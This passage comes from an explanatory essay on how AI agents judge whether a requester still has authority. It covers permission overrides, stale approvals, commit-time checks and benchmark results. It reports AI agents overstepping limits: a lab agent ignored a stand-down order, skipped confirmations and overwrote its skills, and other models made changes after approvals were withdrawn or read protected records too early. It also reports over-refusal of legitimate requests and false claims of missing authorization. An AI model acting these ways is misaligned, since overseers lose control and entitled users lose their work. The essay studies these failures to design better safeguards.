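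5. It logs what the user does, and in the Porto design it also notifies the user's superior.
6. Somebody reviews whether the override was justified. Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, tells organizations to follow up each use as a "nonconformity", a departure from normal procedure.

The design still appears in *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a July 2026 proposal for a health card that patients carry. Its override requires a reason, is logged automatically and is reviewed later.

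The review works only if overrides are rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analyzed a Norwegian hospital's access logs and concluded that staff overrode the rules too often for the overrides to count as exceptions. Overrides made up about 25% of accesses and were concentrated in certain wards, according to *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* (Haigh, Payne and Epstein, 2007). The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in it were uninformative.

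Norwegian hospitals have a second, milder override for ordinary work that the access rules did not anticipate. Hystad's (2014) master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, cites Rostad's later count from eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the milder override 54,096 times, for 17% of all record accesses, and emergency access only 67 times. If each review took two minutes, checking the emergency uses would take a little over two hours, while checking the milder overrides would take about 1,800 hours, or a month's work for 12 people.

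The reasons that staff give also become less useful. Hystad cites a project at one Oslo hospital in which a third of the heaviest users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Norway's auditor general tested four hospital trusts in April and May 2014. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that the systems at all four accepted any word or character as a reason, and that none of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. In two trusts, employees had borrowed each other's logins. In one Oslo department, a nurse had the right to use the milder override, but neither the nurse nor two levels of managers knew it. These findings are more than a decade old and may not describe hospitals today, but they show what can happen when people use an override every day.

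Software can shorten the list of record lookups for reviewers. In a pilot that Hystad describes, a program analyzed 7.3 million lookups and gave 150 an especially high score for unusual behaviour, and the hospital passed 29 of those to managers. The program probably missed many improper lookups, since between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff in two surveys admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason.

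Monitoring can also discourage legitimate access. In one of those surveys, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. Some staff in Hystad's own study said that overriding a denial made them feel mistrusted and as if they were doing something illegal.

One benefit of frequent overrides is that they reveal missing rules. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons suggested how to meet the same needs without an override. One reason that Rostad later recommended adding to the list was for patients who were on a ward but not correctly registered there, which made the system deny access to the staff treating them. Omar's problem is very similar. A company that sees a burst of overrides in one department after a reorganization should probably correct the access rule.

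The method suits hospitals better than supplier payments. Hystad notes that most safety-critical systems deny access when authorization is unclear, while health systems allow it, because a doctor without information may harm a patient. A later review can lead to discipline for someone who misused an override, but it can't recover money from a fraudster's account. Omar's company could give an acting manager authority for 24 hours to pay an urgent invoice, up to a fixed amount, to an account already on file, but not to change account numbers. Omar should have to invoke the rule himself, because an agent that could invoke it whenever it thought he was probably authorized would be acting on its own guess.

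### May the agent extend permissions by inference?

An agent may infer from the finance director's email, the rota and the change log that Omar almost certainly runs accounts payable. The strictest policy would let such inferences narrow the recorded permissions but never widen them. The agent could refuse Dana because it saw signs that she had moved, but it couldn't act for Omar, however strong the evidence. A mistaken or manipulated inference could then cause a refusal, but it could never give someone access that the company hadn't granted. The person refused would also probably complain, so the company would learn of the mistake.

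Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a related limit for agents that change while they work, for example by learning skills or gaining tools. The user sets a fixed ceiling *B*, which contains every effect that the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent's active authority can shrink freely. It can also grow when there is suitable evidence, such as a passed test, but the system always removes whatever lies outside the ceiling. If *P*′ is the authority that the agent would have without the ceiling, then its active authority is

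*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*.

Suppose the ceiling covers reading invoices and editing suppliers' phone numbers, and the evidence seems to support changing bank details too. The agent still can't change bank details, because an action must be both under the ceiling and supported by the evidence. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Evidence that the agent produces can't, because the agent would then be helping to justify an increase in its own authority. A separate check suspends the grant if the agent or its task changes in a way the user did not provide for, even if the next action would be under the ceiling.

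The proposal, published in July 2026, covers changes in the agent and its task, not a requester who has changed jobs. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how it performs, and they acknowledge that a low ceiling would interrupt useful work. It still helps with Omar's case because it separates what the agent may ever do from what it may do now. If the ceiling is the set of permissions recorded under Omar's name, no evidence can unlock a change of bank details for him. If the ceiling is what the agent may do for whoever runs accounts payable, the change falls under it, and the company has to decide what evidence is enough to unlock it for Omar. By Zhang and Zhang's reasoning, some of that evidence should come from a source the agent can't control, such as a new approval from a person.

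The main objection to a narrowing-only policy is that it can't reduce wrongful refusals. The agent would turn away everyone whose permission is missing, along with some people whose permissions are correct but look doubtful. Some of those refused would then start sharing passwords.

A more generous policy would let the agent rely on established practice as well as the records. Authority in a company comes from what its decision-makers want, and the law accepts that they can show this by their conduct, as when a service station owner knowingly lets mechanics give discounts. Suppose every accounts payable manager for ten years has changed bank details from their first day in the job, and the finance director has known about it. If the agent refused Omar, it would be following the database against the decision-makers' wishes. On this view, the agent would only be recognizing authority Omar already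 has.

But an agent that learned from practice at the multinational would have learned that employees use each other's accounts. An agent usually can't tell whether the person in charge knowingly accepted a habit. Its own decisions would also become part of the practice, so one wrong approval would make the next look more normal. The hospital decides in advance who may override a denial, so its overrides are not a precedent for this policy.

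Under a third policy, the agent may never extend permissions itself, but when it suspects that the record is missing one, it must find someone who can grant it. This keeps the protection of the strict policy and makes refusals less disruptive. The agent's inference still helps it decide whom to ask and what to ask, but once the director says yes, the agent is relying on the director's decision rather than on that inference.

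This policy depends on people replying with good answers. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, observe that people often have to make authorization decisions on the spot, and favor either business or security needs depending on their position. The agent can help by telling the director both what the change would allow and what a delay would hold up.

For supplier bank accounts, the duty to find someone is the best of the three policies. Omar will sometimes have to wait even when the agent has correctly inferred his authority. The company can shorten the wait by naming a second approver for when the director is on a flight. For something as harmless as adding a note to a supplier's file, the company can give everyone in finance permission, so the agent doesn't have to infer who has it.

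### A useful refusal

Suppose nobody who can approve Omar's request is available until tomorrow. If the agent only tells him "Access denied", he has to work out what is missing and whom to ask. Employees in Bartsch's study mentioned unclear or ineffective procedures 13 times. A better reply would be:

"I can't change this supplier's account yet because the payments system doesn't list you as accounts payable manager. I've drafted the change and asked the finance director to confirm it. I've also told HR that your record may be out of date. Your request number is 4182, and I'll check for an answer at 9 tomorrow."

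Omar learns from the first sentence which fact is missing, so he can tell whether HR is late or he has misunderstood his new job. An impostor would learn the same fact, which is a reason not to add a list of the documents that would persuade the agent. The fact alone wouldn't help an impostor much, because the director has to confirm it through a channel the agent chooses.

While it waits, the agent should still do the harmless parts of the job that Omar's current permissions allow.

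The agent also has to send the request to the director, not the system administrator who would enter the permission. If the agent contacted only the administrator, the administrator might refuse because the director hasn't approved the request or, worse, carelessly grant it. Ferreira and colleagues warned that a hospital's chain of command is difficult to keep up to date because people often change roles and departments. The agent should therefore check that the person it is about to ask is still the director.

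The request number matters because it helps people follow up. One employee in Bartsch's study complained that SharePoint requests could go unanswered for months with nobody to contact, whereas the slower process for shared folders gave people a request number they could call about. The agent can follow up itself by sending a reminder and then trying the next approver the company has named.

Finally, the agent should report the suspected error to whoever maintains the record. That is HR for Omar's title and the payments system's administrator for his permission. The report should give the current entry, the evidence against it and the date of that evidence, and state that the agent has changed nothing. It should also mention that Dana still seems to have the permission from her old job, since the same handover probably caused both errors. One report is enough, even if Omar makes five requests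 that week.

### Why the agent should not correct the record itself

An agent that can edit the directory should still leave Omar's title to HR, because the company has made HR responsible for job titles, even though the agent's correction would probably be right. A new title can also do far more than settle one request. Where access rules depend on titles, the edit would give Omar every permission that goes with the post, in every program that uses the directory. If a forged email fooled the agent once, the forger would get lasting access instead of a single change.

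The edit would also turn the agent's guess into apparent evidence. Suppose an agent updates 100 records and is 95% sure each time. If its confidence is accurate, about five of the new entries will be wrong, and they will look like entries that HR has checked. Another program, or the same agent a week later, would find a recent title in the official source and treat it as almost certain, even though there was no new evidence for it.

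The agent's own notes can cause the same problem. Zhang and Zhang warn that information an agent saves to memory can influence its later actions. If the agent wrote "Omar runs accounts payable", the note would look like a fact when the agent next read it. The agent should instead record that it inferred this from the director's email, include the email's date, and add that HR has not confirmed it. When Omar makes his next request, the agent should reread the email and look for any later decision, and not count its note as a second source.

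A company can authorize an agent to enter changes that HR or the finance director has already confirmed. The agent is then carrying out a decision by someone entitled to make it, and the change log should name both that person and the agent.

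## Whether authority still holds when the action takes effect

An approval can end between the moment an agent reads it and the moment the agent acts on it. Suppose Omar asks for a change to a supplier's bank account, and the finance director has to approve it:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Omar asks for the change |
| 10:01 | The director approves it |
| 10:02 | The agent reads the approval and starts preparing the change |
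| 10:04 | The supplier phones to say it hasn't changed banks, and the director withdraws the approval |
| 10:06 | The agent submits the change, and the payments system applies it |

The records were correct throughout, and the agent read the right one. It still over-complied, because the approval had ended two minutes before the change took effect. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. It differs from the problem of records that age over months because it arises even when everybody updates the records immediately.

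The same gap can cause a wrongful refusal. If the agent finds at 10:02 that Omar's permission is missing, and an administrator enters it at 10:04, a refusal at 10:06 relies on an outdated check.

The risk grows with the time between reading an approval and acting on it. Suppose the director withdraws 1% of approvals within a day, at a steady rate. The chance of a withdrawal during a four-minute gap is about 0.003%. If an unauthorized change costs $200,000 on average, the expected loss is about $6. If the agent reads an approval in the evening and acts on it 16 hours later, the chance is 0.67% and the expected loss is over $1,300. That chance alone would put the agent's confidence below the 99.5% threshold for changing bank details. Rereading the approval takes almost no effort, so the agent should do it just before acting or refusing.

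### Stale-safety

In *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008) asked how a system can safely use old information about authority when some is unavoidable. In their setting, group members read encrypted documents on their own computers, sometimes offline. A central server keeps the membership list, and each computer periodically refreshes its own copy. If the administrator removes someone, that person's computer keeps opening documents until the next refresh.

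Let *r* be the time of a request, *c* the time of the latest refresh and *p* the time when the computer performs the action. Under weak stale-safety, the refresh at *c* must have confirmed that the action was authorized, but it may have happened before the request. Strong stale-safety also requires the confirmation to come after the request:

*r* < *c* < *p*.

In both versions, any other refresh since the request must have confirmed the authority too.

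Suppose Priya's computer refreshes its copy of a group's membership list at 9:00, and the administrator removes her from the group at 9:05. At 9:10 she asks for two documents, one added at 8:00 and one added at 9:07. An ordinary program would find her name in its copy of the list and open both. A weakly stale-safe program would open only the older document, because the server could confirm at 9:00 that she had a right to read it, and she may have read it already. She never had a right to read the newer one. A strongly stale-safe program would refresh the list after her request, find that she was no longer in the group and open neither, but the need to refresh after each request means nobody could read anything offline.

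Krishnan and colleagues consider either version usable for reading, but they call the weak version risky for changes, because other people may rely on an unauthorized change before anyone can undo it. An agent could therefore use this morning's confirmation to look up an invoice for Omar, but it should get a new confirmation before it changes a bank account.

Strong stale-safety would not have prevented the mistake at 10:06, because the agent checked at 10:02, after Omar's request and before the change, as the definition requires. Krishnan and colleagues also define "timely" versions, which limit both *p* − *c* and *p* − *r*. If the company allowed at most one minute between confirmation and action, the agent would have had to check again at 10:05 or later and would have found the withdrawal. But the director could still withdraw an approval 30 seconds after the last check, before the agent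 acts.

The definitions also leave out the delay between a change and its entry in the official source. Krishnan and colleagues give the example of an employee whose dismissal nobody has entered yet. If the payments system still lists a permission Dana has lost, an agent can satisfy every version of stale-safety and still obey her.

### One complete justification for the exact change

The gap between checking authority and making a change closes only if both happen in one indivisible step, so that nothing can happen in between. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization, because a system "commits" a change when it makes the change permanent. The service that applies the change also checks the authority.

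Two checks can each be correct when made and still together permit too much. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which 256 transfers competed for a team budget that had room for 50. Systems that checked each transfer before applying it let through about 80, because several transfers passed the check before any of them had been deducted from the budget. Systems that coordinated the check with the transfer let through exactly 50.

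Commit-time authorization requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact change. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What has to be true | In Omar's case |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval for this change is still in force | The director has not withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts it depended on still hold | The supplier's file is as the director saw it |
| Dependencies | Any required earlier step is complete | The invoice check has finished |
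| Binding | The submitted change is the approved one | The supplier and account number match |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this line of work | Omar has not cancelled his request |

Different people and systems often own these facts, which makes mistakes easy. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a ticket in a work-tracking system is at version 7 when someone gives approval 3 for a change to its status. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes that approval.

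| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it still in force? | Yes | No |
| Does it apply to version 8? | No | Yes |

A careless service might ask whether any approval is in force and whether any approval applies to the current version. The answer to both questions is yes, and both answers are authentic and up to date. Yet no approval in force covers the ticket as it now stands. In symbols, the careless service checks that for every test there is some justification that passes it. Commit-time authorization reverses the order:

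there is a justification *J* such that, for every test *s*, *J* passes *s*.

Each fact carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the service rejects any combination of facts from different justifications. If approval 4 were still in force, the change could go ahead despite the fault in approval 3, because approval 4 would be complete by itself.

Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in cases constructed for the tests. Real products have had simpler faults. Of 17 published security advisories about since-corrected faults in three agent products, 12 describe an approval that never covered what the agent did, such as an approved command that ran with hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, such as when someone rewrote a script that a user had already approved running. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product,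 so they don't indicate how common such faults are.

Santos-Grueiro also gave a computer-checked proof that a service following the rule never applies a change without a valid justification. The proof assumes that every change passes through the service, that the company's policy lists every fact that matters, and that the owners of those facts report them honestly. An honest report can still be out of date, as with Dana's leftover permission.

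A strict rule can also block actions that should be allowed. In one set of tests, each approval applied to a whole version of a ticket, so editing a field unrelated to the request invalidated the approval. All five models that Santos-Grueiro tested also sent two approved changes together, and the first change produced a new version that invalidated the approval for the second. An approver who had meant to allow both would consider the refusal a mistake. Tying an approval only to the relevant facts avoids many of these refusals. For Omar, those facts would include the supplier's identity and account number, but not its phone number.

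### Being told and having to ask

An agent could avoid many unauthorized changes if it knew that an approval had ended. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 office and software tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the experimenter's software withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The models received either no signal, a factual notice along with the result of their preparation, or a status tool they could consult at any time. Each model had 36 runs under each of these three arrangements, and the service itself did not check authority in those runs.

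| Model | Unauthorized changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

The counts show how many runs the model finished by making an unauthorized change. Fable's counts are out of fewer than 36 runs because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of its runs.

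The results without a signal look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs the models had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the right record would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 still made eight unauthorized changes and Sonnet 5.5 made nine.

The models could use the status tool to learn that an approval had been withdrawn, but they had to think to query it after the withdrawal. GPT-5.6 nearly always did, and performed almost as well as it did with a notice. Sonnet 5.5 did so in a third of its runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. It made none when it received a notice, so it could evidently follow the rule once it knew about the withdrawal. A company that gives its agent a "check approval" tool should therefore also have its software call the tool before every sensitive change.

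A notice that an approval no longer stands has to reach the agent before it acts. Of Qwen's 15 unauthorized changes in cases with a notice, 12 happened because the model sent the change together with its preparation, before any notice could reach it. If no notice arrives, the agent can't tell whether the approval still stands or the notice got lost.

Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, which lets a program pause for a person's approval before carrying out an action. In 23 runs, circumstances changed around that pause, and the toolkit applied all 28 pending changes without authority. More care by the model would not have helped, because it had no turn between the change in circumstances and the action.

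When the service did its own check, it refused all of the unauthorized changes in the 18 tasks and none of the valid ones. Some refusals left a permitted way to finish, such as getting the current version of a fact. Of 42 such cases, GPT-5.6 found the permitted route in 30 and Sonnet in 16. Agents seem to do better when the alternative is clear. In a programming test, the release instructions told agents to publish to a separately approved trial site if they lost approval for the main one. After a refusal, GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet did so in 11 of 12 runs. None of them had checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, although the instructions named a command for it.

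Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a simpler experiment, models received the result of an authority check and had to either go ahead or stop. GPT-5.6 went ahead in only four of 215 cases marked invalid, but it also stopped in all 54 valid cases. It wrote that it would need to check again, which the experiment didn't allow. Sonnet stopped in every invalid case and in 32 of the 54 valid ones. Agents with a way to recheck would probably refuse fewer valid requests.

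### Three remedies and their delays

Companies can limit how long an agent acts on outdated authority by issuing permissions that expire quickly, sending notices when authority changes, or having the service check authority again before it carries out the action.

A program usually proves its permission with a token, a signed digital pass that a service accepts until it expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company's tokens last one hour by default. The program then has to request a new one, and Microsoft's identity system can check again whether to grant access. If an administrator disables an account just after a renewal, the token could keep working for most of an hour. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk.

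An hour matters more for an agent than for a person, because an agent can do so much in that time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, puts the largest possible number of unauthorized actions at

speed × lifetime of the permission.

In a simulation, a sales agent that performed 100 actions per time step, with a permission that lasted 60 steps, carried out 6,000 actions after the company had revoked the permission. When the permission was good for 50 uses instead, the agent stopped after 50, though it would have to renew the permission after every 50 actions. The advantage depends on the agent's speed, however. With slower agents in a simulated bank, permissions limited to 60 uses allowed about 32 unauthorized actions on average, compared with 30 for permissions that expired after a fixed time. Parakhin, who works for the identity software company Okta, also points out that the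 limit restricts the number of actions, not the harm they do. Changing a supplier's bank account once can be enough for a fraudster, so permission to make that change should be good for only one use.

Notifying systems of a change is faster than waiting for a token to expire. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a digital identity standards body, approved three standards that let different companies' systems exchange such notices. One, the Shared Signals Framework, specifies how to deliver the notices securely. Another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines messages about login sessions, such as "session revoked," which means that a session is no longer valid.

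Microsoft's version sends notices when, for example, an administrator deletes or disables an account or somebody resets a password. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that notices may take up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect. The notices would therefore stop Dana quickly if the company dismissed her and disabled her account. But she was transferred, and a transfer often shows up only as a change of groups. An administrator who knows about the transfer can speed this up by revoking her current sessions.

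Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that programs that can receive these notices get tokens that last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, and warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". If a notice failed to arrive, a program could keep using a revoked permission for much longer than under the old system.

Restored access can also take time to register. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and immediately restores it, SharePoint and Teams typically take another 15 minutes to recognize the user, and the email service Exchange takes 35 to 40. An agent that is denied access during that time should wait and try again before telling the person they have no access.

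The third remedy is to have each service an agent uses recheck authority. In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to have these services check roles and permissions on every call instead of relying on an earlier check by the program that coordinates the work. Santos-Grueiro found that the new checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that made the same checks.

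Checking that authority still holds when a change takes effect is harder when one service holds the approvals and another applies the changes. The approval service can issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. The service that applies the change uses up the reservation in the same step. An unused reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn, so it should expire quickly, but not before the service has time to use it. When 16 workers shared one program on a desktop computer, almost none of their changes went through with reservations of a tenth of a second, because the program usually needed longer than that to use them. With one-second reservations, nearly 99% of changes went through.

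| Remedy | How long a withdrawn permission can still work |
|---|---|
| One-hour token | Up to an hour |
| Notice of a disabled account | Up to 15 minutes |
| Updated group membership | Up to a day |
| Permission limited to 50 uses | Up to 50 more actions |
| Reservation | Until it expires |
| Check in the same step as the change | Not at all, once somebody has recorded the withdrawal |

An hour's delay hardly matters when the agent is adding a note to a supplier's file. When it is changing bank details, the payments system should check authority in the same step as the change. Notifying the agent is still useful because it can prevent wasted work and let the agent tell Omar what happened.

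### Approvals that outlive their purpose

An agent that works for months can accumulate approvals, as an employee accumulates permissions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information between tasks, including memories, credentials and permissions. It classifies 435 works and finds that researchers concentrate on how agents store and retrieve this information, and pay less attention to how agents should govern it, repair it or give it up. One danger it describes is a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. The survey does not cover all the research, but the imbalance matters here because withdrawing authority is one of the less-studied topics.

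Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight programming agents in general use in *When Consent Outlives Context*. Some keep a user's approval for later tasks or sessions so that people don't have to answer the same question again. The agent could then repeat the approved action in a different setting, where it might do something else entirely. In the researchers' tests, leftover approvals made attacks on the agents considerably more likely to succeed.

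It is better to record what each approval was for than to have the agent ask every time. Asking every time would be safer in one respect, but people pay less attention as the questions pile up. If the finance director lets the agent update phone numbers for the 40 suppliers in this month's clean-up, the approval should list those suppliers and expire when the clean-up ends. The agent can then make those 40 changes without asking again, but it can't use the same approval to change a bank account in the spring.

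### When an agent decides that a prohibition has lapsed

An agent can also make the reverse mistake of treating a prohibition as outdated when it still holds. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case at a university laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a software tool. An oversight agent objected, and the head of the laboratory decided against the tool for the time being. The oversight agent passed on the order to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged it.

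Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked the agent whether it had any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had found. The head of the laboratory replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and began at once.

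When the installer asked for confirmation, the agent ran it again with a setting that skipped the question. It installed 107 components and overwrote the list of its own 17 skills. After further failures, it tried a command that needed administrator rights, but the computer blocked it. The head of the laboratory noticed and stopped the agent about 12 minutes after the conversation began. The oversight agent found part of the damage the next day, but a full inventory took several days.

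When asked later, the agent said the tool's benefits were so great that they "surely" invalidated the order. Cuadros and Maiga treat this as an after-the-fact story, not as evidence of what caused the behaviour. They also can't tell how much the forwarded thread contributed, because the agent already favoured the tool, had almost unrestricted access to the computer, and had been instructed both to ask first when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". This is also a single case, and one author had built the system and took part in the conversation.

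Still, the agent had an explicit order and no clear decision to lift it. The thread was at most a reason to ask for a new decision. The person who wrote "Continué" could have lifted the order, but the message was ambiguous, and one short question would have settled what it meant. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce earlier refusals, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent giving an old message enough weight.

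That would have prevented the installation, but an enforced prohibition can outlast its reason just as a permission can. Suppose the finance director freezes a supplier's bank details during a dispute, then settles the dispute and forgets about the freeze. When Omar asks for a legitimate change, the agent should leave the freeze in place, tell the director about the request and the settlement, and ask whether the freeze still applies. The director could also set a review date when imposing the freeze. The agent should send a reminder on that date and keep the freeze in place until the director lifts it.

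## How current agents err when they judge authority

Suppose Dana asks an agent to change a supplier's bank details, and it does. One trial isn't enough to tell whether the agent checked that she still runs accounts payable or would have obeyed anyone. Researchers therefore test agents in pairs of simulated worlds. The request, instructions and tools are the same in both, but a fact that determines the requester's authority differs. The agent must carry out the request in the world where the requester has authority and refuse it in the other.

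An agent passes a pair only if it gets both worlds right. An agent that always obeys or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that tosses a coin passes one pair in four. If researchers scored each world separately, all three strategies would get 50%.

Agreement with human reviewers is another common measure that can mislead. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words and for phrases suggesting that a fact was missing. Its decisions matched the reviewers' more often than those of eight of ten AI models. But the rule changed its decision in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the agent could undo the action. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show that a method can score well without responding to such features.

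### Refusing people who have permission

Siu and colleagues built SudoBench from 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm, and tested ten models in April and May 2026. In 45 of the pairs, an employee asks for something that their permissions cover in only one of the two scenarios. In another 45, the agent reads a document containing a task, and the document's author is a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other. In the remaining 45, the author is always a verified colleague, but the permissions cover the task in only one scenario.

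The researchers varied how much information they gave the models. A source label named each document's author and showed whether the software had verified that person. A permission list showed which actions the person could authorize.

| What the model received | Pairs passed | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| Source label | 20.1% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
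| Permission list | 45.9% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Both | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| Both, and software blocks unauthorized actions | 62.9% | 62.9% | 100% |

Without either piece of information, the model received the same text in both worlds, so it could pass a pair only by answering that text in two different ways. The extra information stopped most of the unauthorized actions but hardly changed how many authorized requests the models completed. On average, they failed between 37% and 39% of those requests, regardless of which information they had.

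Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, objecting for example that "this is HR data", and cited nothing about authorization. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, though the software had not indicated this. Adding the permission list to the source label reduced refusals over sensitive data from 27% of failures to 18%, but false claims of a missing authorization rose from 4% to 15% because models misread the list.

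Sensitive data is a good reason to check carefully, since a mistake would do more harm. But a request for it isn't evidence that the requester lacks authority, because people who work in HR ask for HR data every day.

Some of the failures were not deliberate refusals, so the 37% to 39% is an upper limit on how often models deliberately refused. When models had both the label and the list, 15% of their failures on authorized requests came from reaching a five-turn limit, and some others came after a model got an error trying to open a file that the test did not supply.

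The averages also hide large differences between models. With both kinds of information, xAI's Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but declined only 32% of unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models declined at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures are better evidence that agents can be too permissive or too strict than of how often today's agents make either error.

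Many agents may have less information than the models in the test. Siu and colleagues inspected the code of four related open-source programs that connect models to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the person writing or a list of what that person was allowed to do.

Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should enforce authorization. That is sound when the software has the right answer, as it did in their last condition, where it blocked actions using the test's answer key. Dana's company would have to use its permission list instead, which is wrong about both Dana and Omar.

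### Looking too early and stopping too soon

SudoBench gives the agent the deciding facts, but an agent in a company usually has to find them. In DeputyBench, Zhao and Lin placed each deciding fact in a business record that the agent could reach only with ordinary tools, such as a database query. They tested 11 combinations of model and settings on 100 paired tasks. OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of pairs, statistically tied for first with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 59.3%. The worst combination passed 10.3%.

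In 42 of the tasks, which Zhao and Lin call access-gated, looking something up could itself break a rule. Suppose a company's policy lets staff open a new payee's confidential bank record only after the payee passes verification. An agent might look up the policy and open the record in the same step, then discover that verification failed and correctly refuse to pay. But by then it has read a record it wasn't allowed to open on the requester's behalf.

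An agent that opens Dana's whole personnel file to find out which department she works in might also read her salary and sick leave. It should request only the department field, or use the staff directory.

Gemini 4 Neon and GPT 6.2 Astra tied by making opposite mistakes:

| | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT 6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized worlds in which it only read a protected record | 34.3% | 5.7% |
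| Unauthorized worlds in which it took or disclosed something it shouldn't have | 0% | 2.0% |
| Authorized requests it explicitly refused or deferred | 7.3% | 31.8% |
| Pairs passed, access-gated tasks | 10.3% | 72.2% |
| Pairs passed, other tasks | 94.8% | 50.9% |

The other Gemini 4 configuration, Carbon, read protected records too early in 34.7% of unauthorized worlds. GPT 6.2 Sol refused 45.2% of legitimate requests.

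The order in which the agents looked things up explains much of this. Neon and Carbon opened a protected record before or at the same time as the policy in about 46% of their runs. They searched so widely that they nearly always found the deciding fact, but by then they had often broken a rule. Astra and Sol read the policy before acting in 93% of runs, then tended to give up early. In roughly 60% of the authorized tasks they failed, they had never opened the record that would have shown the request was legitimate.

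The tie depends on the mix of tasks. If only 20 of the 100 had been access-gated and each model's pass rate on each type had stayed the same, Neon would have passed about 78% of pairs and Astra about 55%. A company choosing between them should look at the results for tasks like its own.

The scores also depend on how seriously one takes an early read. If Zhao and Lin had ignored early reads that led to nothing else, Neon would have scored 92.7% and Astra 64.8%. They count such reads because nobody can undo them, and because people in a company should have only the access their work requires. That reasoning is convincing for medical or bank records, but applying it to a supplier's opening hours would be excessive.

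Across all 11 configurations, 78.3% of the violations in unauthorized worlds were premature reads. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures an agent made before it had enough evidence, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had enough. These shares suggest that agents have more trouble gathering evidence than interpreting it, but they don't show how common each mistake is in practice, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to select the tasks.

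### Naming the checks in advance

Zhao and Lin then ran an experiment to find out why agents read protected records too early. They wrote 24 new tasks, 12 of them access-gated, and finalized every detail before running any model on them. Four models attempted the tasks with and without a checklist of about 60 words. The checklist included the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions were met.

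| Model | Access-gated pairs passed without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

On the 12 tasks without protected records, all four models passed every pair even without the checklist, so they could evidently find the facts and apply the rules. But without the checklist, they often realized that a rule applied to a record only after opening it.

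With so few tasks, the evidence for each model is weaker than it looks in the table. Across all 24 tasks, only the gain for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhao and Lin also did not test a general instruction such as "check authorization first", so the benefit may require a task-specific checklist written by someone who already knows which rules apply.

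For a few sensitive operations, such as changing suppliers' bank details, a company knows enough to write a checklist in an afternoon. The wording would matter, because Dana would pass a check that says "confirm that the requester has permission." "Confirm whom the finance director last appointed to run accounts payable" would direct the agent to the appointment decision.

### Going beyond what the user asked

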